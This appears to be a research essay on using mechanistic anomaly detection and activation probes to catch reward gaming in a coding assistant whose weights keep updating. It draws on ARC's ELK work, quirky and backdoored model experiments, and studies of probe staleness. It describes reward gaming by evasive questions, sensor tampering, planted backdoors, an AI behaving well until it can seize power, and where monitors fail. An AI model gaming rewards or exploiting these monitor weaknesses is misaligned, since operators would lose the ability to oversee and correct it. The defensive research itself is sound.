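ARC saw this problem in its original proposal. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a robber with a clever defence, or because someone tampers with the sensors. A detector that can distinguish tampering from a defence may also be able to distinguish a defence from the case where nobody tries to steal the diamond. If it can, and the trusted situations contain no robbery attempts, it would flag the defence as suspicious, although the diamond is safe and the AI did what its owner wanted.

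This happens because ARC allows up to a small share, ε, of the good-looking outcomes in the trusted set to have bad reasons. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, so any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the outcomes might be the complete list of good ones. The detector scores a new case using the group that explains it worst.

Suppose 90% of the coding assistant's trusted successes come from routine edits, 9.5% from refactoring and 0.5% from a debugging technique it has just learned, and ε is 1%. Routine edits and refactoring together cover 99.5% of the successes, more than the required 99%, so the list can leave out the new technique. The detector then flags any fix that relies entirely on that technique. Lowering ε to 0.1% would add the technique to the list, but only if the operator could vouch that at most 0.1% of the trusted successes were gamed.

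A frozen model has this problem when it receives new kinds of input. A model that keeps updating also causes the problem itself, because improving means finding new ways to handle familiar requests. Every new skill is rare at first, as gaming is, and under ARC's rule it remains suspect until its share of the trusted set exceeds ε.

False alarms therefore increase as the model improves. Suppose a detector with an old reference flags every dodge and every use of a skill learned since January. If new skills account for 5% of traffic and dodges for 0.5%, one flag in 11 is for a dodge. If new skills reach 20% and dodges stay at 0.5%, only one in 41 is. A 5% false-alarm rate measured on the January requests does not reveal this increase, because none of those requests called for the new skills.

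ARC gave some reasons to persist anyway. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms might still do superhuman work. In uses other than ELK, it may also be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar for human review. But a coding assistant serving millions of requests would soon produce more flagged cases than its reviewers could check.

Experiments can partly answer whether a detector can tell unfamiliar honest work from unfamiliar bad work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied this using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. The researchers fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both groups of hard questions were unfamiliar to the detector, because in practice trusted data may exist only for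 easy cases.

The detector summarised the model's internal readings on the easy questions by their mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how the readings vary together. It gave each new reading x the Mahalanobis distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

which measures distance from the mean in units of normal variation. In the simplest case, with a single reading, being 2 away from the mean scores 4 if trusted examples typically vary by 0.5, but only 0.5 if they vary by 4.

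Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, because a detector could do well just by recognizing the name. They took trusted examples from the easiest quarter of the questions and test examples from the hardest quarter, with names the detector hadn't seen. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. With the best feature and scoring rule, detection averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average score was below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

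The best detector on Mistral still reached 0.926 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer, so it was picking up something other than a wrong output. This is encouraging for detecting clarifying questions that a model asks to avoid answering, since they can read just like honest ones. But these were frozen models with simple planted quirks, so the result doesn't show that a detector would recognise gaming learned from users.

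Grouping the flagged cases may reduce the reviewers' work. Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored image classifier several kinds of odd input and mapped how closely the model's losses on them moved together. Images from an unrelated dataset formed their own clusters, far from the backdoored images. So their method reacts to unfamiliar inputs as well as to bad mechanisms, but it may separate the two. If the same held for code, a reviewer could examine a sample of fixes made with the new debugging technique and clear the whole cluster, though this would be dangerous if the cluster also contained some dodges.

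### Looking for the cause behind two sensors

ARC itself proposes a more ambitious remedy, which is to add a pressure plate under the diamond as a second sensor and investigate why the camera and the plate agree.

A second sensor is useful even without the theory. Neyman recalls an OpenAI experiment in which a robot arm trained to grasp a ball learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to do so. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick. But a sufficiently capable AI could learn to fool both cameras, so ARC looks for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. Both readings come from the diamond being safe when nobody tries to steal it and when the AI fights off a robber, but not when a robber tampers with both sensors.

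The proposed test works like this:

1. On the trusted set, find explanations that account for nearly all the cases in which the camera and the plate both look good.
2. On the new input, require the explanation to account for the camera reading and the plate reading separately.
3. Among the explanations that satisfy both conditions, choose the one that accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between the sensors.
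4. Flag the input if that explanation leaves the agreement unexplained.

The detector does not flag a clever defence. The explanation has to include the defence keeping the diamond safe to account for the two readings, and it already has to include a safe diamond making the sensors agree to account for the trusted set. Together, these explain the agreement. With tampering, the explanation can include the robber fooling the camera and the robber fooling the plate, but leave out the fact that the same robber did both. The agreement is then unexplained, so the detector raises an alarm.

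For the coding assistant, the two sensors might be whether the user's problem stays fixed and whether an independent test passes. A fix made with a new debugging technique would score well on both because the code works. Two signals that reach the operator through the same client log would be a poor choice, because they could agree due to something in the log rather than in the code. If the model asks a question to avoid making an edit, there is no code to test, so the operator would need sensors that still give a reading when the model declines to edit.

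Nobody can run this test on a deployed model yet. It requires a workable definition of "explanation", and in 2022 ARC had mostly postponed work on the test until one existed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what we observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently. ARC's recent work includes a contest to improve estimates of how small random networks behave, and these networks are very different from a commercial coding model.

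### A former ARC researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. ARC recommends his critical posts to readers who want to understand the objections. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he doubts that any boundary exists between good and bad surprises. Suppose an AI is guarding a diamond, and it fights off a robber's swarm of nanobots with a swarm of its own. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could classify this as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still classify tampering as unusual. His former colleagues expected false alarms in such outlandish cases, but he expects them whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. He adds that without a working algorithm, it is unclear whether this disagreement is even meaningful.

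His drill is the more relevant case in a live update loop, because a coding assistant regularly encounters new software libraries and new ways of using them.

Matolcsi describes a later version of the two-sensor remedy, based on what happens when tampering is left half done. Delete half the actions of an AI that honestly guards the diamond, and the robber may steal it, but both cameras will show an empty vault. Delete half the actions of an AI that tampers, and one camera may show the diamond while the other doesn't. He likes the idea and has four doubts about it:

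- Nobody knows how to do the deletion in a principled way, and its connection to ARC's explanations seems tenuous. Crude deletions, or noise added to the AI's activations, might reveal tampering without that theory.
- Checking every subset of actions takes exponential time. Thirty actions have over a billion subsets. This worries him least, because an efficient search can probably avoid most of them.
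- An AI could hire people to tamper, or build another AI to do it. Removing part of that plan may make the tampering fail altogether instead of leaving the cameras in disagreement.
- A robber might tamper while the AI defends the cameras. Deleting half the defence leaves one camera exposed, so the honest AI gets flagged. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

He also questions whether the method would catch an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. Such an AI was always doing whatever helped it gain power, so its betrayal would have the same reason as its earlier good behavior. Defining reasons more narrowly causes false alarms about behavior that is new but harmless. Reward gaming has a milder version of this problem. If normal behavior is described as "the assistant does what earns reward", that description fits January's edits and March's dodges equally well.

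ARC often studies an easier case, in which a slow trusted model defines the right answer and the detector must flag when a faster model would disagree, without running the slow one. Matolcsi is pessimistic about this case too. A strong chess program often picks the same move as an exhaustive search, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to steps of the search. An operator with an archived checkpoint doesn't need to match activations, because the old model is about as fast as the new one and can be run directly. But the old model's answers aren't reliable on anything the newer model learned later.

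The replies mostly concern how to find explanations. Matolcsi's companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, raises the worry that explanations must accept some facts without explaining them, such as "Obama" following "Barack". If an explanation also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked" in this way, it can miss deception. Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything inside the computation and accept only facts about the outside data without explanation. ARC would prefer the simplest such facts, and a claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself.

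Matolcsi had also argued that ARC had no way to decide what to explain first. Christiano replied that ARC no longer needs to decide this when explaining the model itself, because it wants one explanation, roughly the size of the model, learned as the model trains. He conceded that ARC must still choose which facts about the outside world to include. He also agreed that an AI being aligned guarantees nothing about any AI it builds.

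None of this answers the objection about the drill. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, listed false positives among the objections he found most serious, though he noted that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. Today's statistical detectors avoid the doubts about explanations but still raise false alarms.

### Which pair to use

If the current model is compared with a reference that never changes, false alarms increase as the model improves, because new skills also look like deviations. If the reference is updated to follow the model, gaming eventually becomes part of the reference and is no longer flagged. Combining two references probably gives the best coverage. The first is a fixed set of trusted inputs, run through the current weights, which keeps a habit that develops gradually from becoming part of what counts as normal. The second is a set of recent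 episodes that have passed a check independent of the reward, which allows new skills to count as normal once they are verified.

The operator should keep the two sets separate and score every output against both. A bug fix that looks unusual compared with January's requests but matches verified fixes from last week is probably a new skill. A question that matches neither set should go to a reviewer. If an output matches January's set but none of the recent episodes, the verified set may have a gap. For example, a set built from test results would be missing questions. With Keenan and colleagues' method, both sets could probably share the same altered copies of the weights, so the second set would add relatively little computation.

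There is indirect evidence that using recent traffic alongside a fixed set improves detection. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors did modestly better when they could use unlabelled test data as well as trusted examples. In image tests by Keenan and colleagues, comparing test samples with one another raised the average defence rating from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 1, probably because the backdoored samples shared a mechanism and clustered together. Both experiments used frozen models and neither verified the recent data, so they support combining two kinds of data more than they support combining a fixed set with recent traffic in particular.

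The pair still misses gaming that was present in January and also fools the people or tests that verify recent episodes. Adding the first checkpoint wouldn't help, because it games the reward in the same way. It is still worth archiving, since storage is cheap and the saved requests may not cover every later question about January's model.

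## Building a trusted set and refitting the detector to each version

Fixed requests and verified recent episodes can serve as references only if they contain little gaming. An operator who refits the detector must confirm this again each time the weights change, which happens almost five times a day at Composer's fastest pace.

### How much gaming a trusted set may contain

Under ARC's rule, bad reasons may make up at most a small share, ε, of the trusted set. The detector accepts a new output only if every group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the normal cases also explains that output.

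Suppose that 70% of the coding assistant's clarifying questions in the trusted set arise because the user left out a requirement, 28% because two files contradict each other, and 2% because asking a question avoids the penalty for a bad edit. With ε at 3%, a group of reasons must explain at least 97% of the questions. Only the group of all three reasons (100%) and the group of the first two (98%) meet this threshold. Both groups explain a new question about a missing requirement, so the detector accepts it. The group of the first two reasons doesn't explain a question asked to avoid the penalty, so the detector flags it.

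The operator can set ε too low or too high. At 1%, only the group of all three reasons is large enough, and that group explains dodges, so the detector lets them pass. At 30%, missing requirements are a large enough group on their own, so the detector flags honest questions about contradictory files. In this example, any ε from 2% to just under 28% works.

Honest behaviour may also come in many small varieties. ARC imagines a billion equally common ways for an object to stay put, with ε at one in a billion. Each way is as rare as tampering is allowed to be, so the detector can't distinguish it from tampering, even though every one was in the trusted set. The detector would have the same problem at an ε of 1% with a coding assistant that had 200 debugging habits, each used in 0.5% of its fixes. ARC thinks such false alarms can be managed, either by making ε small enough or by having the AI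 choose plans so that the reasons behind them occur in their usual proportions.

The rule also needs reasons that behave like terms in a sum, each of which the detector either keeps or drops whole. If a group could pick out any individual case, someone could tailor that group to any new output, and the test would be uninformative.

Nobody can list a large model's reasons in this way yet. Today's statistical detectors instead measure how closely a new case resembles the trusted ones. They keep only the rule's requirement that contamination (the share of gamed examples in the trusted set) be small.

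### How many episodes to check

An operator can estimate contamination by checking a random sample. If a share *p* of all episodes is gamed, a sample of *n* contains no gaming with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

So 300 episodes without any gaming put the gaming share below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. If one of the *n* episodes in the sample is gamed, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the share is below about 1% takes about 470 episodes.

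Repeating this for each checkpoint of a five-hour loop takes 1,440 verified episodes a day. At two minutes each, that is 48 hours of reading, or six people working eight-hour days. An operator with a smaller team could spread 300 checks over the day, about 60 per checkpoint. That would bound the day's average at 1%, but each checkpoint only at 5%.

The sample also has to match the behaviour the detector will judge. Suppose clarifying questions make up 1% of traffic and a third of them are dodges. Dodges are then 0.33% of traffic, and a random sample of 300 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the operator would correctly conclude that less than 1% of traffic is gamed. But the detector compares each new question with the questions in the trusted set, and a third of those are dodges. A separate sample of 300 clarifying questions would have contained about 100 dodges.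 Edits, refusals and tool calls each need their own sample too, which multiplies the work.

Reviewers also miss some of the gaming they read. If they recognise only a fraction *s* of it, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). The operator can estimate *s* by mixing known examples of gaming into the review queue, perhaps ones that reviewers removed from earlier trusted sets. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, *s* is about 0.8, and the sample has to grow from 300 to 375 to keep the same bound.

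Reading every episode in the trusted set removes the sampling error but not the reviewers' mistakes. If a third of the candidate questions are dodges and reviewers remove 90% of them, dodges still make up 4.8% of what remains.

### What can count as verification

Operators can't use the reward to verify that an episode is honest, because gaming is behaviour that the reward scores too highly. Suppose 5% of episodes are gamed, and the operator keeps only those above a reward cut-off that 95% of gamed episodes and 60% of honest ones clear. The gamed share then rises from 5% to 7.7%. The same objection applies to a judge model whose scores feed into the reward. A good independent check can also lose its independence later if developers see that it works well and start training on it.

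Delayed outcomes, such as whether an edit caused a bug report within a month, are one alternative. They arrive long after the loop has replaced the checkpoint that made the edit, so they verify only that checkpoint's answers to old requests. They may also miss the same problems as the reward. If the reward counts edits that users keep for an hour, counting edits that last a month measures the same thing better, but it still can't penalise the model for avoiding an edit.

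An expert auditor can look for the cause of a behaviour as well as its result. For example, when the model asks a clarifying question, the auditor can search the codebase to see whether the answer was already there. This is slow and probably takes more than two minutes. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people who judged answers under time pressure accepted more wrong ones after the model had been trained on human feedback.

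Tasks with checkable answers take the least effort per checkpoint because they run automatically. Tests can check edits, provided the model can't access the tests. To check the model's clarifying questions, an engineer could write requests in pairs, one complete and one missing an essential fact. A question is necessary only when the fact is missing, so nobody has to read the answers to know which questions were honest. The model may still behave differently if it recognises the tasks as artificial.

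Checkable tasks also tend to be easy ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* treats easy examples as trusted because a person can verify them, but it warns that setting an alarm threshold on them could be a problem. A threshold that flags 5% of easy honest cases would flag 26% of hard honest cases if those scored one standard deviation higher. AUROC can miss this increase. In the quirky-model tests it compared hard honest cases with hard dishonest ones, so a shift that raised both sets of scores equally would leave it unchanged.

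A deeper problem is that verification mostly checks results, while the detector needs examples in which the model acted for the right reasons. Keenan and colleagues state that the operator must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted examples as well as the outputs. For example, a model that asks questions to avoid risky edits will sometimes ask one when the request really is ambiguous. An auditor would approve that question, and the trusted set would then include an example produced by the avoidance mechanism.

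The paired tasks could help here if the engineer also varied the risk, giving the model one request to change a payments table and an equally complete request to change a help page. If the model asks more questions about the payments table, risk is causing some of them. The operator then has reason not to trust questions about risky edits until someone has looked more closely, although the comparison doesn't identify which individual questions are dodges.

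### Fitting a Gaussian to the activations

The simplest detector applies the Mahalanobis distance to the model's activations. An operator would refit it to each checkpoint like this:

1. Run the trusted examples through the current checkpoint and record the activations at one or more layers.
2. Compute their mean μ and covariance Σ, which together define a Gaussian, the multidimensional version of a bell curve.
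3. Record the same activations for each new case and compute its distance from μ.
4. Flag the case if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen on trusted examples left out of the fit.

The covariance matters because a combination of readings can be unusual even when neither reading is unusual alone. Suppose two readings each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A case with readings of 2 and 2 scores about 2.1, while a case with readings of 2 and −2 scores about 8.9, although every reading is two standard deviations from its mean.

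Estimating all those correlations takes a lot of data. A layer of a large model has thousands of activations, and 300 examples can show variation in at most 299 directions. So a sample large enough to bound contamination at 1% may be too small to fit the detector well. The original quirky-model experiments avoided most of this problem by using a probe to reduce each layer to a single number, then applying the Gaussian to those numbers. Their average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

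In follow-up work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by varying the names in the prompts. Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier account of the Mistral experiments, gives a somewhat higher average of 0.87. It also shows that this average is misleading, because the distance separated normal from quirky answers almost perfectly on most tasks but was unreliable on science questions, the sentiment of reviews and whether one sentence implies another.

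Detection failed on science questions partly because of an accident in how the researchers split the data. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. A trusted set built only from test results has a similar imbalance between edits and questions.

On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.909 on Mistral but 0.494 on Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the population quirk. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop an important anomaly that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI decided to give the work a lower priority.

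Johnston and colleagues found that detectors' success closely tracked one ratio, the squared distance between the average activations for normal and quirky prompts divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. Computing the ratio requires labelled examples of the quirk. They looked for a substitute that needed no labels, but the variance of the model's outputs explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation between normal and quirky activations. An operator who has kept confirmed examples of one kind of reward gaming can calculate the ratio for that kind at each new checkpoint. If nobody has found a kind of gaming yet, the operator has no way to know whether the detector would catch it.

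Adding more detectors of the same type would probably help little. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that, across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that measures how isolated a case is from its neighbours, and 0.99 with those of one based on learned features of the activations. The update also covers a more mechanistic approach, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the model were switched off. These estimates were less redundant, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes worked modestly where activations gave no signal. But none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that look only at activations, and simply combining the two kinds didn't improve detection either.

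### Comparing how losses respond to small changes in the weights

Keenan and colleagues call their method functional attribution. It compares how losses move across slightly altered copies of the weights, and doesn't rely on activations. The default score is

score(*x*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ corr[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)], summed over the examples *z* in *T*

where *T* is the trusted set, *w* is an altered copy, ℓ is the loss and *ŷ* is the unaltered model's own answer to *x*. For a language model, ℓ is the average loss over the tokens in that answer. The correlation runs across all the copies, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

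Suppose three altered copies give a trusted example losses of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.23. An honest new case has losses of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.56, which rise and fall in step with the trusted example's, so the correlation is 1. A reward-gaming case with losses of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.48 has a correlation of only 0.11. The researchers chose correlation because it ignores the size of the swings. Losses on anomalous cases tend to vary more when the weights change, and those larger swings could dominate a measure that depended on size.

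The altered copies come from a random walk that begins at the current weights. Each step moves the weights slightly towards a lower loss on a batch of clean examples, pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. The examples used for the walk can't be in *T*, so an operator needs two clean sets. The language-model tests used 313 examples for the comparison and 4,096 for the walk.

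Reading 4,096 episodes at two minutes each would take about 137 hours, so the operator would have to check the larger set by sampling. If a random sample of 300 contained no gaming, the full set would probably contain at most about 41 gamed episodes. That may be good enough, but nobody seems to have measured how much gaming in the larger set the method can tolerate.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned two small open models to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. They measured detection at three points during training. They also trained Gemma 2B to give the reply when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, a trigger with no fixed wording.

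| Model and trigger | Examples seen in training | Triggered prompts that got the planted reply | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, tag | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B, tag | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.988 |
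| Llama 8B, tag | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, biography | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution had its largest advantage on the tag early in training, when the backdoor was still unreliable. This is encouraging for catching a habit as it forms, but the AUROC counts only prompts on which the model behaved as the researchers intended. At Llama's first checkpoint, that excludes the 52% of triggered prompts that didn't produce the planted reply, so the result provides little evidence about detecting a tendency that is present but hasn't yet changed the output. The method also remained effective on a model trained to disguise its activations.

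### What refitting does for a changing model

The three training checkpoints are the closest these experiments come to a live update loop. At each one, the method starts again from the current weights. It draws new altered copies, records new losses on the trusted examples and computes new correlations. Unlike a frozen probe, this score has no stored direction that could go out of date. A Gaussian that the operator refits to every checkpoint has the same advantage and needs far less computation. (Probes that stay fixed while the weights change need other remedies.)

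Refitting the detector requires choosing which answer counts as correct for each trusted example, because the formula above needs a loss on each one and that loss depends on the answer chosen. Keenan and colleagues' published procedure uses the current model's own answer for both trusted and new examples, so someone has to recheck the model's answers on the trusted examples after each update.

The operator could instead keep January's verified answers and measure the March model's loss on those. This would avoid rechecking, and an answer that took a month to verify could still be used with every later checkpoint. But the detector would be measuring how the current model handles an answer it might no longer give. The weights that support an old honest edit may have little to do with how the model now makes honest edits. The definition of the score allows stored answers, but I know of no experiment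 that compares the two choices on a changing model.

Checking only the answers that have changed since the last checkpoint would miss cases where the model gives the same question for a different reason, which mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch. It would still catch cases where the model used to respond with an edit and now responds with a question.

### How contamination weakens the score

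Keenan and colleagues contaminated a trusted set to see how quickly detection got worse. They used an image classifier with a backdoor that a faint overlaid picture triggers. With a clean trusted set, the default score had an AUROC of 0.984. The AUROC fell to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted images carried the same trigger, to 0.971 at 2%, and to 0.931 at 5%. When 5% of the images instead carried a trigger for a different backdoor, the AUROC was still 0.983.

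Much of this tolerance comes from scoring each case by its average correlation with the whole trusted set. Suppose any two honest cases have a correlation of 0.5, any two dodges have 0.6, and an honest case and a dodge have 0.1. With a clean set, honest cases score 0.5 and dodges score 0.1, a gap of 0.40. If dodges make up 5% of the set, the gap is still about 0.36. If they make up a third, as among the coding assistant's questions in March, the gap shrinks to 0.10.

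Comparing each case with the most similar group makes the detector more accurate on clean data but less tolerant of contamination. One version of the score averages the correlations within each class of trusted image and takes the highest average. It did best with clean data, at 0.997, and fell furthest at 5% contamination, to 0.878. Comparing questions only with trusted questions is a similar approach. It is usually sensible, but a few dodges among the trusted questions can make up a large share of the examples used for comparison.

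The result for a different backdoor suggests that the detector can still notice new gaming when the trusted set contains old gaming. This helps an operator who knows that January's model had some undetected habit. But recent traffic is most likely to contain the current model's gaming, which is the kind that harms detection, and repeatedly renewing the trusted set can add more of it. The test also covers only one image model and goes no higher than 5%.

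### Fitting the work into five hours

Functional attribution is slow. On a single H100, a widely used data-centre chip, scoring 939 examples on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 altered copies took about 6 hours and 45 minutes, or 26 seconds per example. A training loop that replaces the checkpoint every five hours would have done so before the calculation finished. Scoring the same number of examples on Gemma 2B took 3 hours and 10 minutes, or about 12 seconds per example. The detectors based on activations needed roughly a tenth of a second per example.

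The easiest way to save time is to use fewer altered copies, because the work grows in proportion to their number. In Keenan and colleagues' image tests, performance was unstable below 100 copies and settled at around 250. With 250 copies, the Llama calculation would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, but that number would need testing on a language model, for which Keenan and colleagues used 1,000. A smaller trusted set also saves some time. On the same image model, the gains from adding trusted examples diminished beyond 250.

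More hardware also helps, up to a point. The random walk has to run one step at a time, but many machines can score different outputs on the same altered copies. The published procedure scores a whole batch during the walk, so to score outputs that arrive later, an operator would have to repeat the walk or store the copies. At two bytes per weight, 250 copies take up 4 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and would take up 500 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

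Even with 250 copies, one H100 could score only about 2,450 live outputs in five hours after processing 313 trusted examples. Scoring all 400 million of Tab's daily requests would take about 30,000 H100s if Tab were the size of Llama 8B. So functional attribution can only be used as a second stage, as Keenan and colleagues suggest. Anything the faster first stage misses never reaches it, which limits how much its higher accuracy can help.

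Human review takes longer than the computation. Processing 313 trusted examples with 1,000 copies takes about 2 hours and 15 minutes on one chip, and an operator can shorten that by renting more chips. Checking 300 new answers takes a reviewer ten hours. An operator could run checkable tasks automatically on every checkpoint, have auditors read a sample each day, and fit the slower detector only to some checkpoints. Most checkpoints would then never get a detector whose trusted set a person has checked.

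### Planted anomalies and learned gaming

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers planted in a model whose weights then stayed fixed. Planted behaviour tends to be separate from the model's ordinary behaviour, as the theory behind functional attribution assumes.

In Keenan and colleagues' simplified analysis, detection works when

*R*² · *A* > 1

*R* measures how much more the trusted examples share loss-affecting directions in weight space with honest new cases than with anomalous ones. *A* measures how much more the losses on anomalous cases change than those on honest cases when the weights change. In a tiny image classifier with a planted backdoor, the product of the two was 1.15, just above the limit. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently. If a model uses much of the same computation for learned gaming as for honest work, *R* and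 *A* could both be close to 1, which would make the two hard for the detector to distinguish.

They did try one anomaly that wasn't exactly a backdoor, using the quirky arithmetic models. The method perfectly separated Alice's answers from Bob's when it also compared test cases with one another. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the activation-based detectors had also reached AUROCs of 1.0 on arithmetic. The population and sentiment questions on which those detectors failed with Llama would be a more informative test.

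Other researchers have tried to detect reward gaming directly. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on the activations of two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of gaming. This gaming is closer to what an operator fears, but the model still learned it from collected examples, and the classifier needs labelled gaming to train on. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) instead uses gradients to detect gaming that isn't apparent from the model's written reasoning. Gradients describe how the weights would change in response to an example.

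*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closer to a live loop, because its model can learn to game during reinforcement learning. In a number puzzle, the model can earn full reward by looking at a prohibited file or by learning that the target is always at the lowest end of a range. The researchers reduce the reward using an internal measure of the unwanted behaviour, computed on either the current model or a frozen reference copy. They find that removing the prohibited attempts from training does not reliably prevent the gaming. Using a detector to clean the next checkpoint's training data could fail in the same way, since Composer learned to make broken tool calls from data that excluded them.

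## Keeping a fixed monitor working after the weights change

An operator who can't recheck answers for every checkpoint can instead fit a monitor once and reuse it on later checkpoints. Researchers have tested this mostly on activation probes, so claims about how well a fixed anomaly detector keeps working are mostly inferences from those tests.

### What a probe reads

To build a probe for evasive questions, an engineer collects a few hundred questions that reviewers have labelled evasive or honest and records the activations at one layer. The engineer then fits one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A new question gets the score

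*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The weights define a direction, and changes in the activations at right angles to that direction have no effect on the score.

When an update turns the direction that separates evasive from honest questions, the damage depends on the size of the turn. Suppose a model has only two activations, and in January its honest questions cluster around (0, 0) and its evasive ones around (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each activation within a cluster. The probe's score is the first activation, and the alarm threshold is 2. If later updates turn the line joining the cluster centres by 60 degrees, the evasive questions centre on (2, 3.5). The two centres are still 4 apart, but only 2 apart along the probe's direction.

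| Turn | Distance along the probe's direction | AUROC of January's probe | Evasive questions flagged | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 |
| 30° | 3.5 | 0.993 | 93% | 0.998 |
| 60° | 2.0 | 0.921 | 50% | 0.998 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 2% | 0.998 |

A 30-degree turn does little harm here. At 60 degrees, the AUROC is still fairly good, but the monitor misses half the evasive questions.

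### How often fine-tuning makes a probe stale

Evan Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* measured the staleness of four probes after updates to two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Combining probes, layers, updates and training samples gave 2,520 results.

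| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning through an adapter | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

A live update loop resembles the fine-tuning rows, because it trains the weights instead of compressing them.

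Across all updates, the personal-information probe lost at least 0.05 in 57% of results, compared with 8% for the refusal probe. The refusal probe stayed fairly stable even though some of the updates retrained the model's refusals, so an operator can't tell which monitors need checking just from what the latest update taught the model.

In a small side test of 12 comparisons, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUROC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. This is especially relevant to reward gaming, where a monitor usually has to read the response because the model can reply to the same request with either an honest or an evasive question.

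Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. In 42 cases Duan retrained the probe on the updated model's activations and regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the activations still encoded the distinction, but in a different way. A second repair, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix *A* that converts new activations into old ones, and applies the original probe to *Ax*. This repaired all 111 results that needed it, though by a lenient standard, since regaining half the loss or reaching an AUROC of 0.70 counted as a repair. The personal-information probe exceeded that standard and returned to roughly its original AUROC of 0.855.

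Realignment can fail when the model's behaviour has changed. If March's model dodges some of the prompts used to fit the matrix, the fit may map the activations behind those dodges onto the ones behind January's honest answers. Leaving out prompts whose answers have changed would reduce this risk, though the model may also give the same answer for a different reason.

Duan could partly predict which probes would perform worse after an update, using facts available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and how well the probe had separated its two groups. For a kind of update absent from the predictor's training data, predicted and actual losses in performance had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a table of past averages. The improvement over the table was small when the model was unfamiliar, but there were only two models to learn from. An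 operator with dozens of probes could use such predictions to decide which to recheck first.

### Why other tests found almost no loss

Tsatsos (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos fitted probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained on 800,000 examples prepared with that stronger reasoning model. The direction separating harmful from safe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

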